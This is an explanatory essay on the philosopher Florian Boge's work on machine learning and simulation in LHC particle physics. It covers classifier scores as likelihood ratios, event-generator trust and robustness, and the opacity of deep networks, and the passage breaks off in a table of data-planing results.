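# Florian Boge on machine learning in particle physics and the LHC

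## How an LHC search uses a classifier, and what Boge asks about it

Florian Boge is a philosopher of science at TU Dortmund University in Germany. Much of his work concerns the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), where physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva accelerate and collide protons to study elementary particles. Many of the particles they look for decay before reaching any sensor, so physicists infer them from what the particles leave behind. To do this, they use computer simulation and, increasingly, machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a program to data and nobody writes its rules by hand. Boge asks when such results deserve trust and whether the people who obtain them understand what they have found.

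Boge came to the subject through The Epistemology of the Large Hadron Collider, a research unit (*FOR 2063*) that the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded from 2016 to 2025. A physicist and at least one philosopher, historian or social scientist jointly led each of its projects, according to the DFG. Boge was a postdoctoral researcher in the project on LHC data as evidence, which took its cases from ATLAS, one of the collider's large detectors. The University of Wuppertal's *The impact of computer simulations and machine learning on the epistemic status* lists the physicists Christian Zeitnitz as one of the project's leaders and Michael Krämer as a former leader. The project first studied simulation and added machine learning in a second phase, according to the DFG's *The impact of computer simulations on the epistemic status of LHC data*.

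Boge has been an assistant professor in Dortmund since the summer of 2023. He leads a group there on scientific understanding and deep neural networks, funded by the DFG's Emmy Noether programme for junior research groups. TU Dortmund's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence from a Philosophical Perspective* puts the grant at about €700,000 for the first three years. According to the DFG's *UDNN*, one of the group's questions is whether networks that predict well for unexplained reasons will shift the goal of science from understanding to pure prediction.

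Boge's papers follow the stages of an LHC search fairly closely. *Polycratic hierarchies and networks* (Boge and Zeitnitz 2020) is about how the simulation models at the LHC fit together, and *Why Trust a Simulation?* (Boge 2021) is about what justifies relying on them. His 2022 article in *Minds and Machines*, on deep neural networks, is the source of the argument about network parameters below. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) discusses whether such networks have concepts. *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* (Boge and de Regt 2025) draws on Henk de Regt's theory of understanding. TU Dortmund's *Project-Related Publications* lists a 2026 paper on discovery algorithms by Boge, Krämer and Zeitnitz in *Erkenntnis*, and a forthcoming paper by Boge, *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, on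 mismatches between what a program optimises and what its users want to know.

### From detector current to claim

At full intensity, up to a billion proton collisions occur each second in an LHC detector. The resulting particles deposit energy in layers of sensors, and the electronics turn these deposits into currents. Boge and de Regt put the data flow at about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) per second. A system of fast filters, called the trigger, discards most of the data and passes on some hundreds of megabytes per second. A discarded event (one recorded proton collision and everything that follows from it in the detector) cannot be recovered, so physicists have to decide in advance which patterns to keep. They take their criteria from hypotheses about the physics, which means that theory shapes the data before any analysis begins.

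The surviving raw data are lists of numbers describing activity in each part of the detector. Software joins neighbouring deposits into tracks and works out each track's momentum and direction, and often the type of particle that made it. Physicists call these quantities low-level features, meaning that they are close to the detector reading. They then use the low-level features to calculate high-level features, such as the mass of a particle that decayed in flight. A detector has on the order of 100 million readout channels, and an analysis may end up with around ten high-level features.

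The Higgs boson, whose discovery CERN announced in 2012, shows how this works. It decays almost at once, sometimes into two photons. If the photons have energies E₁ and E₂ and fly apart at an angle θ, then, in units where the speed of light is 1, the mass m of whatever produced them follows from the relativistic relation between energy and momentum:

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

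Here p₁ and p₂ are the photons' momenta, and the last step uses the equality of a photon's energy and the magnitude of its momentum. Two photons of 62.5 GeV each (a GeV is a unit of energy and, in these units, also of mass) flying in opposite directions give m = 125 GeV, the mass of the Higgs boson. Photons of 100 and 80 GeV at an angle of about 89 degrees give the same mass. Physicists calculate the mass because it can be the same in events where the photons' energies are quite different.

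A photon pair with the right mass doesn't prove that a Higgs boson decayed, because known processes also produce photon pairs, some of them at 125 GeV. Events that contain the process being sought are called signal, and events from known processes that resemble it are called background. The expected background comes largely from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles and their interactions other than gravity. When the pairs are plotted by mass, the background forms a smooth, falling curve, and Higgs decays add a narrow bump to it. The claim of discovery rests on this excess, which is a property of the whole collection of events.

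When there is no bump to look for, physicists count the events that pass some selection and compare the count with the number they expect from background. If they expect 100 background events, chance moves the count by about √100 = 10. A count of 108 would therefore mean little, while 160 would need an explanation, provided the estimate of 100 was correct.

### What a classifier's score means

Photon pairs are an easy case. Often signal and background differ only in how many features combine, and no single histogram separates them. Statistics supplies an ideal quantity for that situation, the likelihood ratio

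r(x) = p(x | signal) / p(x | background),

which compares how often signal and background events have the features x. By a theorem known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other selection keeps more signal for the same amount of background let through. Unfortunately nobody can write these probabilities down for realistic collisions. Estimating them by brute force from simulated events fails too: with twenty features and ten bins for each, the histogram has 10²⁰ cells to fill.

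A classifier, a trained program that scores each event as more like signal or more like background, avoids the problem. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe the method in *Machine Learning*, a chapter in the Particle Data Group's standard review of the field. Physicists simulate events of both kinds, so every event has a label, 1 for signal and 0 for background. They choose a deep neural network, a many-layered mathematical function with adjustable numerical parameters, that turns the features of an event into a score s between 0 and 1. A loss function measures how bad each score is. The usual loss is −log s for a signal event and −log(1 − s) for a background event, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the event was signal and 2.3 if it was background. An algorithm averages the loss over the training events, computes which small change to each parameter would lower the average,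 makes the change and repeats. This training is called supervised because the labels supply the right answers. Physicists then measure the network's performance on labelled events that they kept out of the training.

Duarte and colleagues derive what the score converges to if the fit is perfect. It is the probability that an event with features x is signal, in a population mixed like the training set. With equal numbers of signal and background events the proportions cancel, leaving

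s = p(x | signal) / [p(x | signal) + p(x | background)], and therefore r = s / (1 − s).

A score of 0.9 gives r = 0.9/0.1 = 9, which means that features like these are nine times as common in signal events as in background events.

An event that scores 0.9 has a 90 per cent chance of being signal only if half the sample is signal, and in LHC samples the fraction is far smaller. If one event in a thousand is signal, the odds before looking at the score are 1 to 999. A score of 0.9 multiplies them by nine, which gives a chance just below 1 per cent. If the hypothetical particle does not exist, the chance is zero, though many background events will still score 0.9.

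Physicists use the score to rank events, then set a threshold and count the events above it. Suppose a search expects 100 signal events among 100,000 background events. Chance fluctuations in the background would be about 316 events, enough to hide the signal. If a threshold keeps half the signal and 1 per cent of the background, 50 signal events remain among 1,000 background events, and the fluctuation falls to about 32. The search is now feasible, though not yet convincing. But physicists get those two percentages from labelled events, which come from simulation, so the percentages will be off if simulated and real collisions differ. Duarte and colleagues locate the real systematic uncertainty here, because a wrong estimate of the classifier's performance produces a wrong result, while poor training data may only produce a weaker classifier.

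### Parameters without content

Physicists can thus say quite precisely what a classifier's output means. Boge's 2022 argument concerns the numbers inside it, and he makes it with a network small enough to write out:

y = w · max(Wx + b, 0) + c

The input x consists of two numbers, W and w hold weights that multiply the values passing through the network, b and c are offsets, and "max" replaces negative values with zero. One textbook solution sets every entry of W to 1, with b = (0, −1), w = (1, −2) and c = 0. Inputs of (1, 0) or (0, 1) then give 1, and inputs of (0, 0) or (1, 1) give 0. The network can model "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, or a circuit in which current flows when exactly one of two switches is on. Which of the two it models depends entirely on what its user takes the inputs and output to stand for. In either case, the −2 in w doesn't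 stand for anything and is there because it gives the correct outputs.

The equation of a damped oscillator, d²X/dt² + γ dX/dt + ω²X = 0, also has many uses. For a weight on a spring, X is the position, t is the time, γ measures the friction and ω fixes the frequency. X might instead be the concentration of a chemical around its normal level, and then γ and ω take on new meanings too. Boge argues that a change of subject reinterprets the oscillator equation symbol by symbol, whereas in a network it reinterprets only the inputs and outputs. He calls network models instrumental in the sense of being devoid of content, since most of their parts need no meaning for the predictions to work. Ordinary statistical models come close to this, though the mean and width of a bell curve at least describe something about the data.

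Being unrealistic does not stop a model from offering a possible explanation. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled residential segregation with two colours of counters on a chessboard, where each counter moved if too few of its neighbours shared its colour. No city works like that, but the counters stand for households and the moves for relocations, so the model offers a possible explanation of how mild preferences can divide a town. A network's weights offer no such explanation, even when its output is accurate.

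This matters for understanding, even if the predictions are good. Boge uses de Regt's account, in which scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a model built from a theory that is intelligible to them. One test of intelligibility, as Boge and de Regt present it, is whether scientists can see characteristic consequences of the theory without doing an exact calculation. Anyone who knows the oscillator equation can see that more friction makes the swings die away sooner, whereas no physicist can say what changing one of a classifier's thousands of weights would mean for colliding protons.

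### From output to understanding

Boge holds that physicists can learn about nature from a classifier only if they do three things, and in an ordinary LHC search they do all three.

Before training, physicists conceptualise the inputs and outputs. They interpret currents as energy deposits, reconstruct tracks with momenta from the deposits, and derive masses from the tracks. They also have to conceptualise the labels. Collisions are quantum processes in which different routes to the same outcome can interfere, so sorting them into "signal" and "background" is already a theoretical decision. Boge and de Regt note theoretical reasons for treating high-energy interactions much like ensembles of classical ones.

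A trained signal-background classifier represents the likelihood ratio, through s/(1 − s). The mathematics guarantees this only if the inputs and labels already mean something. The same network may fit unlabelled columns of numbers from an unknown source equally well, but nobody could say what ratio its output represented.

Finally, they connect that output to a physical mechanism, using knowledge from outside the network. If more events pass the threshold than the background can account for, the excess becomes evidence for a particle because the signal hypothesis describes how such a particle would be produced and how it would decay. In the two-photon case, physicists use particle theory to explain the bump as the result of collisions that created Higgs bosons, which then decayed. A search without a signal hypothesis could run into trouble here because it has no such explanation available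 in advance.

An anonymous referee of the 2022 article thought this underestimated the network. In image recognition, researchers have found individual nodes that respond to edges or to particular hues, and a large technical literature tries to make such features explicit. The referee suggested that training may leave the network with an internal model of patterns in the data, from which people could learn directly. Boge replied that models are tools that conscious agents use to know things, and that he sees no good reason to count present networks as such agents. In his view, the internal model does not exist unless scientists construct it, and talk of one is a metaphor for the fact that interpreting a network in the right way can suggest new models to people.

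Boge's reply depends on the view that a structure is a model only if someone uses it, and he offers little to persuade those who disagree. He has since made some concessions on related questions. In 2024 he repeats that researchers do not use the weights to represent anything about the system they study, but he allows that the function as a whole may represent some aspects of that system in a limited sense. He also accepts that networks develop substructures that play some of the roles that concepts play in human reasoning.

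Other philosophers dispute how much the missing content matters. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats machine-learning models as highly idealised toy models, much like Schelling's, which can succeed without resembling their targets. This challenges Boge's contrast, though Schelling's counters had an interpretation from the start and a network's weights usually have none. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) agrees with Boge that, in the usual practice, nobody does the interpretive work that would make a network's parts stand for something. The paper makes an exception for networks whose architecture is constrained by theory. A physicist who builds a known symmetry into a network gives part of it a meaning before training starts, and Boge's general claim about networks does not obviously cover that case.

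## Simulating the collisions and deciding whether to trust the simulation

Training and testing a classifier both rely on simulated events, so the question of whether to trust the simulation arises before anyone trains a network.

Physicists cannot in practice calculate a whole collision from quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of the Standard Model. *The Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics* (van Beekveld, Bothmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of terms in the calculation grows factorially with the number of outgoing quarks and gluons. The practical limit is fewer than ten of these particles, and a realistic collision has hundreds. Physicists therefore divide each collision into stages and use event generators, programs that simulate collisions by random sampling from physics models.

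### From two protons to a detector signal

Boge and Zeitnitz go through these stages for the ATLAS experiment. A proton consists of quarks and gluons, which physicists call partons. The hard process is the most violent encounter between a parton from one proton and a parton from the other, and it is where a Higgs boson or an unknown particle would appear. How often two protons produce particles c and d depends on a quantity called the cross section:

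σ(pp → cd) = Σ ∫∫ f(a, x₁) f(b, x₂) σ(ab → cd) dx₁ dx₂

The sum runs over the types of parton, a and b, and f(a, x₁) is the probability density for finding a parton of type a with a fraction x₁ of its proton's momentum. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, supplies σ(ab → cd) as a series in powers of a coupling of about 0.12, and physicists drop everything after the first few terms. They can't calculate f in this way, so they fit it to measurements. A standard form at low energy, according to van Beekveld and colleagues, is

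x f(x) = A xᵏ (1 − x)ᵐ F(x),

where the data fix A, k, m and the flexible function F. QCD then determines how f changes at higher energies. Even the separation of proton structure from parton collision is an assumption, which theorists have proved only for a few kinds of process.

The program then simulates the parton shower, in which partons radiate gluons, much as accelerated electric charges radiate light, and the gluons radiate further gluons. It adds one emission at a time, and each step depends only on the one before. If P(t) is the rate of emission at step t, the probability of no emission between t₀ and t₁ is exp(−∫P dt), the same formula that gives the probability that a radioactive nucleus has not decayed. P comes from an approximation to QCD that becomes infinite when a gluon is emitted exactly parallel to its parent. Programmers therefore stop the shower at a cutoff, which they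 justify partly by the limits of the instrument rather than by the theory, since no detector could separate two nearly parallel partons.

At lower energies the partons bind into hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons and pions. The series expansion no longer works here, so generators use simplified models of this process, called hadronization. In string models, the field between a quark and an antiquark forms a narrow tube that stores about 1 GeV per femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres). As the two move apart, the tube breaks and its energy creates a new quark and antiquark. Cluster models instead group the partons into neutral clumps that decay into hadrons. Both kinds of model are inspired by QCD but have free parameters that physicists fit to data.

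The remaining parts of the two protons also interact, and this interaction is called the underlying event. Generators model it as additional parton collisions with their own showers. They reuse the functions f for these collisions, with some modifications, although Boge and Zeitnitz report that there is no clear theoretical reason for doing so.

Finally, a program called Geant4 follows each surviving particle through a model of the detector's shape, materials and magnetic field. Only the rates at which particles decay in flight come purely from theory. For electrons that lose energy in matter, the program uses convenient formulas that approximate the theory and agree with measurements. Collisions between hadrons and atomic nuclei are the hardest to model, and for some the program interpolates between measured values. The output imitates the detector's electronic signals, so physicists can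 run the same reconstruction software on simulated and real events.

### Why the stages stand or fall together

Boge and Zeitnitz give two examples of why we can't test each stage of the simulation separately and then trust the whole.

A physicist simulating the production of two top quarks may include the possibility of an extra gluon in the hard process to make it more accurate. The shower can also add a gluon to the same two quarks, so simply combining the two calculations would count some events twice. Generators therefore need rules for which calculation handles which gluons. A shower that works well alone can give wrong results when combined with a more accurate hard process.

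The other example involves colour, the QCD counterpart of electric charge. Partons from the hard process and the underlying event can exchange colour connections, which changes where the strings run and how many hadrons they produce. Generators that include this colour reconnection fit data from gentle collisions better. But the probability of reconnection is correlated with the hadronization parameters, so physicists have to fit those parameters again. Whether a value of a hadronization parameter is correct depends on what the generator assumes about reconnection.

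Boge and Zeitnitz use these cases to revise a 1999 account by the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who described simulation as a hierarchy with theory at the top. Scientists use the theory to build a general model of a system, then add starting values and boundary conditions to get a dynamical model. They simplify this into something a computer can run, and interpret the output as a model of the phenomenon. For the shower, they start with QCD's emission probabilities, add a starting energy and a cutoff, compute a chain of random steps, and end with a picture of a spray of partons. The stages of the hierarchy are not deduced from one another, and each can introduce errors.

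This works for single stages if theory can share the top of the hierarchy. In the hard process, theory shares it with the fitted functions f, and in string models with the physical picture of a tearing string. Boge and Zeitnitz call such hierarchies polycratic, meaning "having several rulers". For some nuclear collisions in the detector, only measured data are at the top.

A hierarchy describes how people build a stage of the simulation, but it does not explain how the simulation gives them knowledge of a Higgs boson. For this purpose, Boge and Zeitnitz replace the hierarchy with a network. Nobody observes the hard process directly, so physicists have to infer it from detector signals. That inference depends on models of the shower, hadronization, the underlying event and the detector, and on the links between those models. Some links run against the order of the stages. For example, the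 detector's resolution helps to set the shower's cutoff.

The physicist Mättig (2018), in *Validation of the Simulation of Collision Events at the LHC*, takes nearly the opposite view. He writes the simulation as a product,

P = Mₖ × … × M₂ × M₁ × T,

where T is the true distribution of some quantity, P is the predicted measurement, and each M is a table of probabilities for one step, such as the chance that an event with one mass ends up with another. If physicists validate every M, they have validated the product. The detector supplies his best evidence. ATLAS physicists mapped the material in its innermost part by recording where particles had struck it. The map revealed cables that were more spread out than in the simulation, a cooling pipe filled mostly with gas instead of liquid, and a capacitor that the simulation had left out. They then corrected the simulation.

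Boge and Zeitnitz agree that physicists can test much of the detector simulation piece by piece, for example by firing particles at thin foils. They have the better argument about the event generator, where Mättig's product is less secure. Mättig concedes that the ordering of steps there is only approximate because it neglects quantum interference, though he cites theoretical arguments and tests that support it. Colour reconnection is a harder case for him because it makes the right settings for one factor in the product depend on another.

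They give two justifications for trusting the network. Physicists validate it as a whole by comparing its output with data from many processes, and test new generator versions this way for years before analysts rely on them. These tests can't rule out errors that cancel each other. Physicists also check that the models cohere, meaning that theory can explain why they fit together and that new code doesn't spoil results that were right before. If the whole network fails after someone adds a component, the fault is probably in that component or its connections.

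Winsberg and the philosopher Johannes Lenhard had found that climate models are similarly entangled, which makes it hard for scientists to trace an error to one module. Boge and Zeitnitz think particle physicists are better placed. QCD determines many of the links between their models, and they can control the beams and test detector materials in isolation. Climate scientists can observe rain and temperature directly, but they cannot run a controlled experiment on the climate, and their theoretical foundations are less settled. The particle physicists' advantage is smallest in hadronization and the underlying event, where QCD constrains the models least.

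### Relying on a simulation without believing its models

Why trust an experimental result that depends on a simulation with so many approximate or fitted parts? In *Why trust a simulation?*, Boge (2021) appeals to robustness, the stability of a result when models, parameters, data or settings change. *Tune In and Find Out*, Boge's short companion essay, takes the underlying logic from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. A result might be an artefact of one particular model, but if it stays the same when the model changes, that explanation is ruled out.

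A result has *conceptual robustness* if it stays stable when the modelling assumptions change. Suppose an analysis gives a top-quark mass of 172.5 GeV with a string model and 172.9 GeV with a cluster model. Physicists can report the 0.4 GeV difference as a hadronization uncertainty. The resulting claim about the mass is weaker but no longer depends on choosing one model.

To check *methodological robustness*, physicists vary how they use simulated data in the analysis. They may simulate a histogram for each possible mass and see which one matches the real data. Or they may calculate as much as they can from theory and use simulation mainly for the detector's response and the background. If the methods agree, the result is less likely to be an artifact of either one.

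Physicists can also keep the model and change the values of its free parameters. A set of these values is called a tune, and a result that stays stable across different tunes has *parametric robustness*.

LHC simulations lack *inverse parametric robustness*, which would require their parameters to keep the same values when physicists fit them to different data. The Standard Model's parameters, 27 by Boge's count, appear to meet this requirement. But the teams at ATLAS and CMS, the LHC's other large general-purpose detector, each keep several tunes of the same generator for different purposes. Boge also cites a 2018 proposal by Gennaro Corcella and colleagues to tune a generator on the same data they are analyzing. To avoid circularity, they would use quantities that depend on hadronization but hardly on the mass they want to measure.

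Boge concludes that physicists can rely on a simulation to reach credible results without believing that its models describe what happens in a collision. He compares tuning to calibrating a pressure gauge, where a technician adjusts a link until the readings are right, and the link need not resemble anything in the gas. On this view, the models are cognitive instruments that help people draw inferences.

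A model with unstable parameters may still represent something, just as a coefficient of friction describes something about surfaces even though it changes from one surface to another. But Boge needs only the weaker claim that using a model successfully does not oblige anyone to believe it, and the multiple tunes support that claim well.

I find the robustness argument itself more vulnerable.

The difference between two models measures their error only if they go wrong in different ways. Boge and Zeitnitz report that string and cluster models have grown more alike as physicists adapted both to better data, so the gap between them could shrink while a shared error remained. Albrecht, Sjöstrand and Zhukov (2026), in *Global tuning of hadronic interaction models with accelerator-based and astroparticle data*, warn that models of this type are not guaranteed to give correct results over the full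 range of collision conditions. Robustness is thus a good reason to trust a simulation where data have tested the models, but a weaker one in the unexplored regions where physicists often search.

### When the simulation trains and tests a classifier

The distinction between poor training data and a wrong estimate of performance comes from Duarte and colleagues, not from Boge, and an invented example puts numbers on it. A classifier's efficiency is the fraction of signal events that it keeps. Physicists calculate the number of signal events that the collider produced as

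produced = (selected − expected background) / efficiency.

Suppose physicists select 300 more events than they expect from background. If the simulated efficiency is 0.60, they infer that the collider produced 500 signal events. If the true efficiency is 0.50, it produced 600, so their result is one-sixth too low. If the background is negligible, the chance variation in the 300 events is only about 17, which corresponds to about 29 produced events at the simulated efficiency. More data would reduce the relative size of the chance variation but not the bias.

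Now suppose that poor training events have produced a weaker classifier, which keeps 40 per cent of the signal, so that 240 of the 600 events pass. Physicists who know that the efficiency is 0.40 divide 240 by 0.40 and still get the right answer, 600, though with less precision.

Errors in the background can be worse. In the earlier example of 50 signal events among 1,000 background events, a 5 per cent error in the expected background is as large as the whole signal.

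Physicists therefore correct the simulation with real data wherever they can. Mättig describes how they do this for electrons, using Z bosons that decay into two electrons. They know the Z boson's mass, 91.19 GeV, from an earlier collider. If the measured energies of both electrons are 1 per cent too high, the mass peak appears near 92.1 GeV, and physicists adjust the energy scale. They also use these decays to measure what fraction of electrons the detector picks up, and change the simulation to match.

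For backgrounds, physicists use control regions, which are selections close to the one of interest but with almost no signal. In one ATLAS search for a hypothetical partner of the top quark, they reversed one selection requirement to obtain mostly ordinary top-quark pairs. The ratio of real to simulated events there was 1.01 ± 0.15. They rescaled the simulation, tested it in an intermediate region and extrapolated to the signal region, where they expected 3.8 ± 1.0 background events. They found eight events, an excess that Mättig considers compatible with chance. The last extrapolation still depended on simulation, and physicists estimated its uncertainty by comparing several QCD models.

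A more recent technique corrects simulated jets, the narrow sprays of hadrons that quarks and gluons produce. Some searches look for a jet with several dense cores, or prongs, and simulations often get its internal structure wrong. *A method for correcting the substructure of multiprong jets* (2025) derives a correction for single prongs by comparing the radiation inside prongs of simpler jets in data and simulation. It then multiplies the corrections for all the prongs in a jet. If four prongs had corrections of 1.10, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05, the simulated jet would count as about 1.10 jets. Physicists can then recalculate the classifier's efficiency and its uncertainty. The method assumes that a prong radiates in much the same way in a simple jet and a crowded one, which its developers checked in both data and simulation.

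When no direct measurement is available, physicists vary the uncertain inputs to the simulation, called nuisance parameters, and see how the efficiency changes. This resembles Boge's parametric robustness, although Duarte and colleagues present it as ordinary error analysis that works for any selection, with or without a neural network. They also describe a way to train a classifier so that its score depends less on a nuisance parameter. A second network tries to predict the parameter from the score, and the loss function penalises the classifier when the prediction succeeds. The resulting classifier usually separates signal from background somewhat less well.

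Duarte and colleagues warn that if the uncertainty is just the difference between two calculations, this training can make the difference small while the true error stays large. This matters for conceptual robustness because a classifier trained to give the same result with the string and cluster models will do so even if both are wrong. Its stability therefore cannot rule out that the result is an artefact of a mistake the models share.

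### Networks inside the simulation

Neural networks now also perform parts of the simulation. *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics Phenomenology at the LHC* (Ubiali 2026) reviews networks that approximate hard-process calculations, fit the functions f and imitate particle showers in the detector. Some networks replace several stages of the simulation at once.

How much this changes depends on what the network replaces. When it approximates a hard-process calculation, physicists can still do the slow calculation for selected cases and compare the results. Physicists obtained the functions f from fits long before they used networks. According to Ubiali, the NNPDF collaboration uses one deep network and about 5,000 data points to determine eight of these functions, and physicists can judge the result as they judge other fits. But a network trained on simulated detector showers can reproduce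 the original simulation's errors and add its own.

A technique that works well in a classifier may not work as well in a simulator. In *BitHEP*, Krause, Wang and Winterhalder (2026) restricted about 63 per cent of a classifier's weights to −1, 0 and 1, and its accuracy in telling quark jets from gluon jets fell only from 0.839 to 0.834. The same restriction gave mixed results in networks that simulate a detector, depending on the size and type of network. A simulator has to reproduce how often every kind of event occurs, while a classifier only has to separate two groups of events.

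Boge's distinction between relying on a simulation and believing its models carries over easily to neural networks, since few people would take a network's weights for a description of colliding protons. His and Zeitnitz's appeal to coherence applies less well. If one network leads from the hard process straight to reconstructed particles, there are no intermediate models whose links physicists could check against QCD, and no obvious component responsible for an error. Robustness is also harder to establish, because two networks trained on the same simulated events may agree only because they reproduce the same mistakes. Even a crude string model allows another kind of check, because it implies that when a quark, an antiquark and a gluon fly apart, most hadrons should appear between the gluon and either of the other two, and physicists can look for that pattern in the data.

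## Finding out what a trained classifier has learned

Physicists can train a classifier on a well-tested simulation and measure the classifier's efficiency without knowing which properties of the events it relies on. In a 2022 article, Boge divides this ignorance into two kinds and claims that one of them sets deep networks apart from all earlier scientific models.

### Two kinds of opacity

Boge starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. Opacity can differ between people and can shrink as they learn more.

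*How-opacity* (Boge writes "h-opacity") is not knowing how a network arrives at the function it computes. *What-opacity* ("w-opacity") is not knowing what information in the data the network has learned to use. A physicist may know every line of the training algorithm and still not know whether the classifier separates events by the mass of a decayed particle, the angle between two jets or some quirk of the simulation.

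Computer simulations share how-opacity with deep learning, since nobody can follow all the steps of a run, but Boge holds that they lack what-opacity. Programmers turn a description of the target, such as a parton that radiates gluons, into code, so the program already contains whatever connects the starting values to the output. In deep learning, people describe the data in advance, and the algorithm extracts patterns that nobody wrote down.

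Boge too quickly dismisses as a confusion the reply that it may be just as unclear which features of a simulation's starting values make it succeed. A climate modeller who has written every line of a program may still not know which feature of the ocean temperatures produced a simulated drought. The answer is somewhere in the program, just as a network's answer is somewhere in its weights, but Humphreys's definition is about what a person knows. Simulations do have an advantage, though a smaller one than Boge claims, because their variables already have names, so a modeller knows what to vary.

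How-opacity alone need not prevent understanding. Sullivan points out that people can learn from Schelling's model of segregation without knowing which programming language it runs in, or whether it runs on a computer at all. For Sullivan, the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. Boge accepts the point about Schelling and considers his own three steps to understanding compatible with Sullivan's view. But physicists can hardly collect evidence for a link until they know what in the data they are trying to link, and what-opacity makes that hard to know.

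### What deep networks gain from physicists' features

Boge's main example comes from *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson 2014). In the paper's main task, the signal is a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson of 425 GeV, which decays into a W boson and a charged Higgs boson of 325 GeV. The charged Higgs boson decays into another W boson and the known Higgs boson, which decays into two bottom quarks. The background is pairs of top quarks, which also decay into two W bosons and two bottom quarks. The detector registers the same kinds of particle in both cases, and only their energies and directions differ.

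Each simulated event had 21 low-level features, mostly the momenta and directions of the observed particles, and seven high-level features, which were masses that physicists calculate for possible intermediate particles. Baldi and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier: boosted decision trees, which combine many small flowcharts of yes-or-no questions; shallow networks, which have one layer between input and output; and five-layer deep networks. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen signal event scores higher than a randomly chosen background event. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

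| Classifier | Low-level features | High-level features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

Adding the masses to the low-level features raised the AUC of the trees and the shallow network by about 0.08. The deep network did better without the masses than the trees or the shallow network did with them. Baldi and colleagues concluded that deep networks are "automatically discovering the insight contained in the high-level features".

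Boge's papers differ on how much the deep network gained from the masses. He calls the gain modest in his 2022 article and in his 2024 paper on concepts, whereas Boge and de Regt write that some deep networks did not benefit from the high-level information. "Modest" is right, because the AUC rose from 0.880 to 0.885 and repeated training runs varied by only 0.001 to 0.002. For a sample of 100 signal events and 1,000 background events, with an uncertainty of 50 on the background, the expected significance of a discovery rose from 4.9 to 5.0 standard deviations. A six-layer network also gained 0.005 in AUC, so the extra layer did not make the masses unnecessary.

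The small gain means that the masses add little to what a network can already get from the momenta. It doesn't mean that any part of the network calculates a mass. Baldi and colleagues trained separate networks to calculate the seven masses from the low-level features, with good accuracy, but this shows only that a network can calculate them.

The deep network's score with the masses alone, 0.800, deserves more attention than Boge gives it. The low-level features must contain useful information that the seven masses leave out, and the deep network found some of it. To see what it was, Baldi and colleagues set thresholds that rejected 90 per cent of the background and looked at which events passed. A shallow network trained on the masses kept mostly events with masses typical of the signal. The deep network, trained on the low-level features, kept those and also events from regions where background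 dominates. So physicists know roughly where the additional events lie but not what distinguishes them, which makes this a case of what-opacity even though people had chosen every ingredient of the simulation.

Deep networks sometimes have a smaller advantage over other methods. In a second task, the signal was pairs of supersymmetric particles (hypothetical partners of the known ones) and the background was pairs of W bosons. With only low-level features, boosted trees reached 0.850, a shallow network 0.867 and the best deep network 0.876.

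This result supports an objection by the computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard. Boge claimed that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, but Søgaard points out that researchers commonly attribute a very similar opacity to other learning methods. He argues that size is enough to cause it, because nobody can take in a decision tree with a million nested conditions, even though anyone can read a small one. In the supersymmetry task, a physicist would find it about as hard to say which combinations of momenta the boosted trees relied on as which ones the deep network relied on. Boge has since acknowledged that other sufficiently flexible learning methods may raise the same problem. The deep network does stand out in the Higgs task, but only because it found more information than the other methods.

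### Removing a quantity to see what is lost

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, looked for a more direct way to find out which quantities matter. Their method, data planing, reweights events so that a chosen quantity no longer separates signal from background. They then train new networks on the reweighted events and see how far performance falls.

Suppose there are 100 signal events, 80 of them with a high mass, and 100 background events, 20 of them with a high mass. A classifier that labels high-mass events signal and low-mass events background gets 80 events of each kind right, an accuracy of 80 per cent. To plane away the mass, a physicist weights each event by 50 divided by the number of events of its own kind in its mass bin. A high-mass signal event then gets a weight of 50/80 = 0.625 and a low-mass one 50/20 = 2.5. For background events the two weights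 are swapped. Signal and background now each have a total weight of 50 at high mass and 50 at low mass. The events that the classifier gets right now have a total weight of 100 out of 200, an accuracy of 50 per cent, and no other rule based on the mass does better.

Now suppose that, in both mass bins, the electron flies closer to the beam than the positron in 60 per cent of signal events and 40 per cent of background events. After planing, a network can still use this difference to classify 60 per cent of events correctly. The physicist learns that the mass was not the only useful information.

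Chang and colleagues applied the method to a simulated particle, the Z′, which had a mass of 1,000 GeV and decayed into an electron and a positron. The background was electron–positron pairs produced through a photon. The networks received only the energies and momenta of the two particles.

In one version, the Z′ interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, as the photon does. (For a fast electron, handedness describes whether its spin points against its motion or along it.) Signal and background then differ only in the mass of the pair. In the other version, the Z′ interacts only with left-handed particles, which makes the electron tend to follow the incoming quark. Since the quark usually carries more momentum than the antiquark it meets, the electron usually ends up closer to the beam than the positron. Physicists express this through the rapidity,

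y = ½ ln[(E + p) / (E − p)],

where E is a particle's energy and p its momentum along the beam. The useful quantity is the rapidity difference |y(electron)| − |y(positron)|. Chang (2018), in *Learning Physics from Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives these AUCs for the deep networks:

| Training data | Z′ with equal couplings | Left-handed Z′ |
|---|---|---|
| Energies and momenta | 0.989 | 0.989 |
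| The same, with the mass added | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Mass planed away | 0.494 | 0.626 |
| Mass and rapidity difference planed away | not needed | 0.532 |

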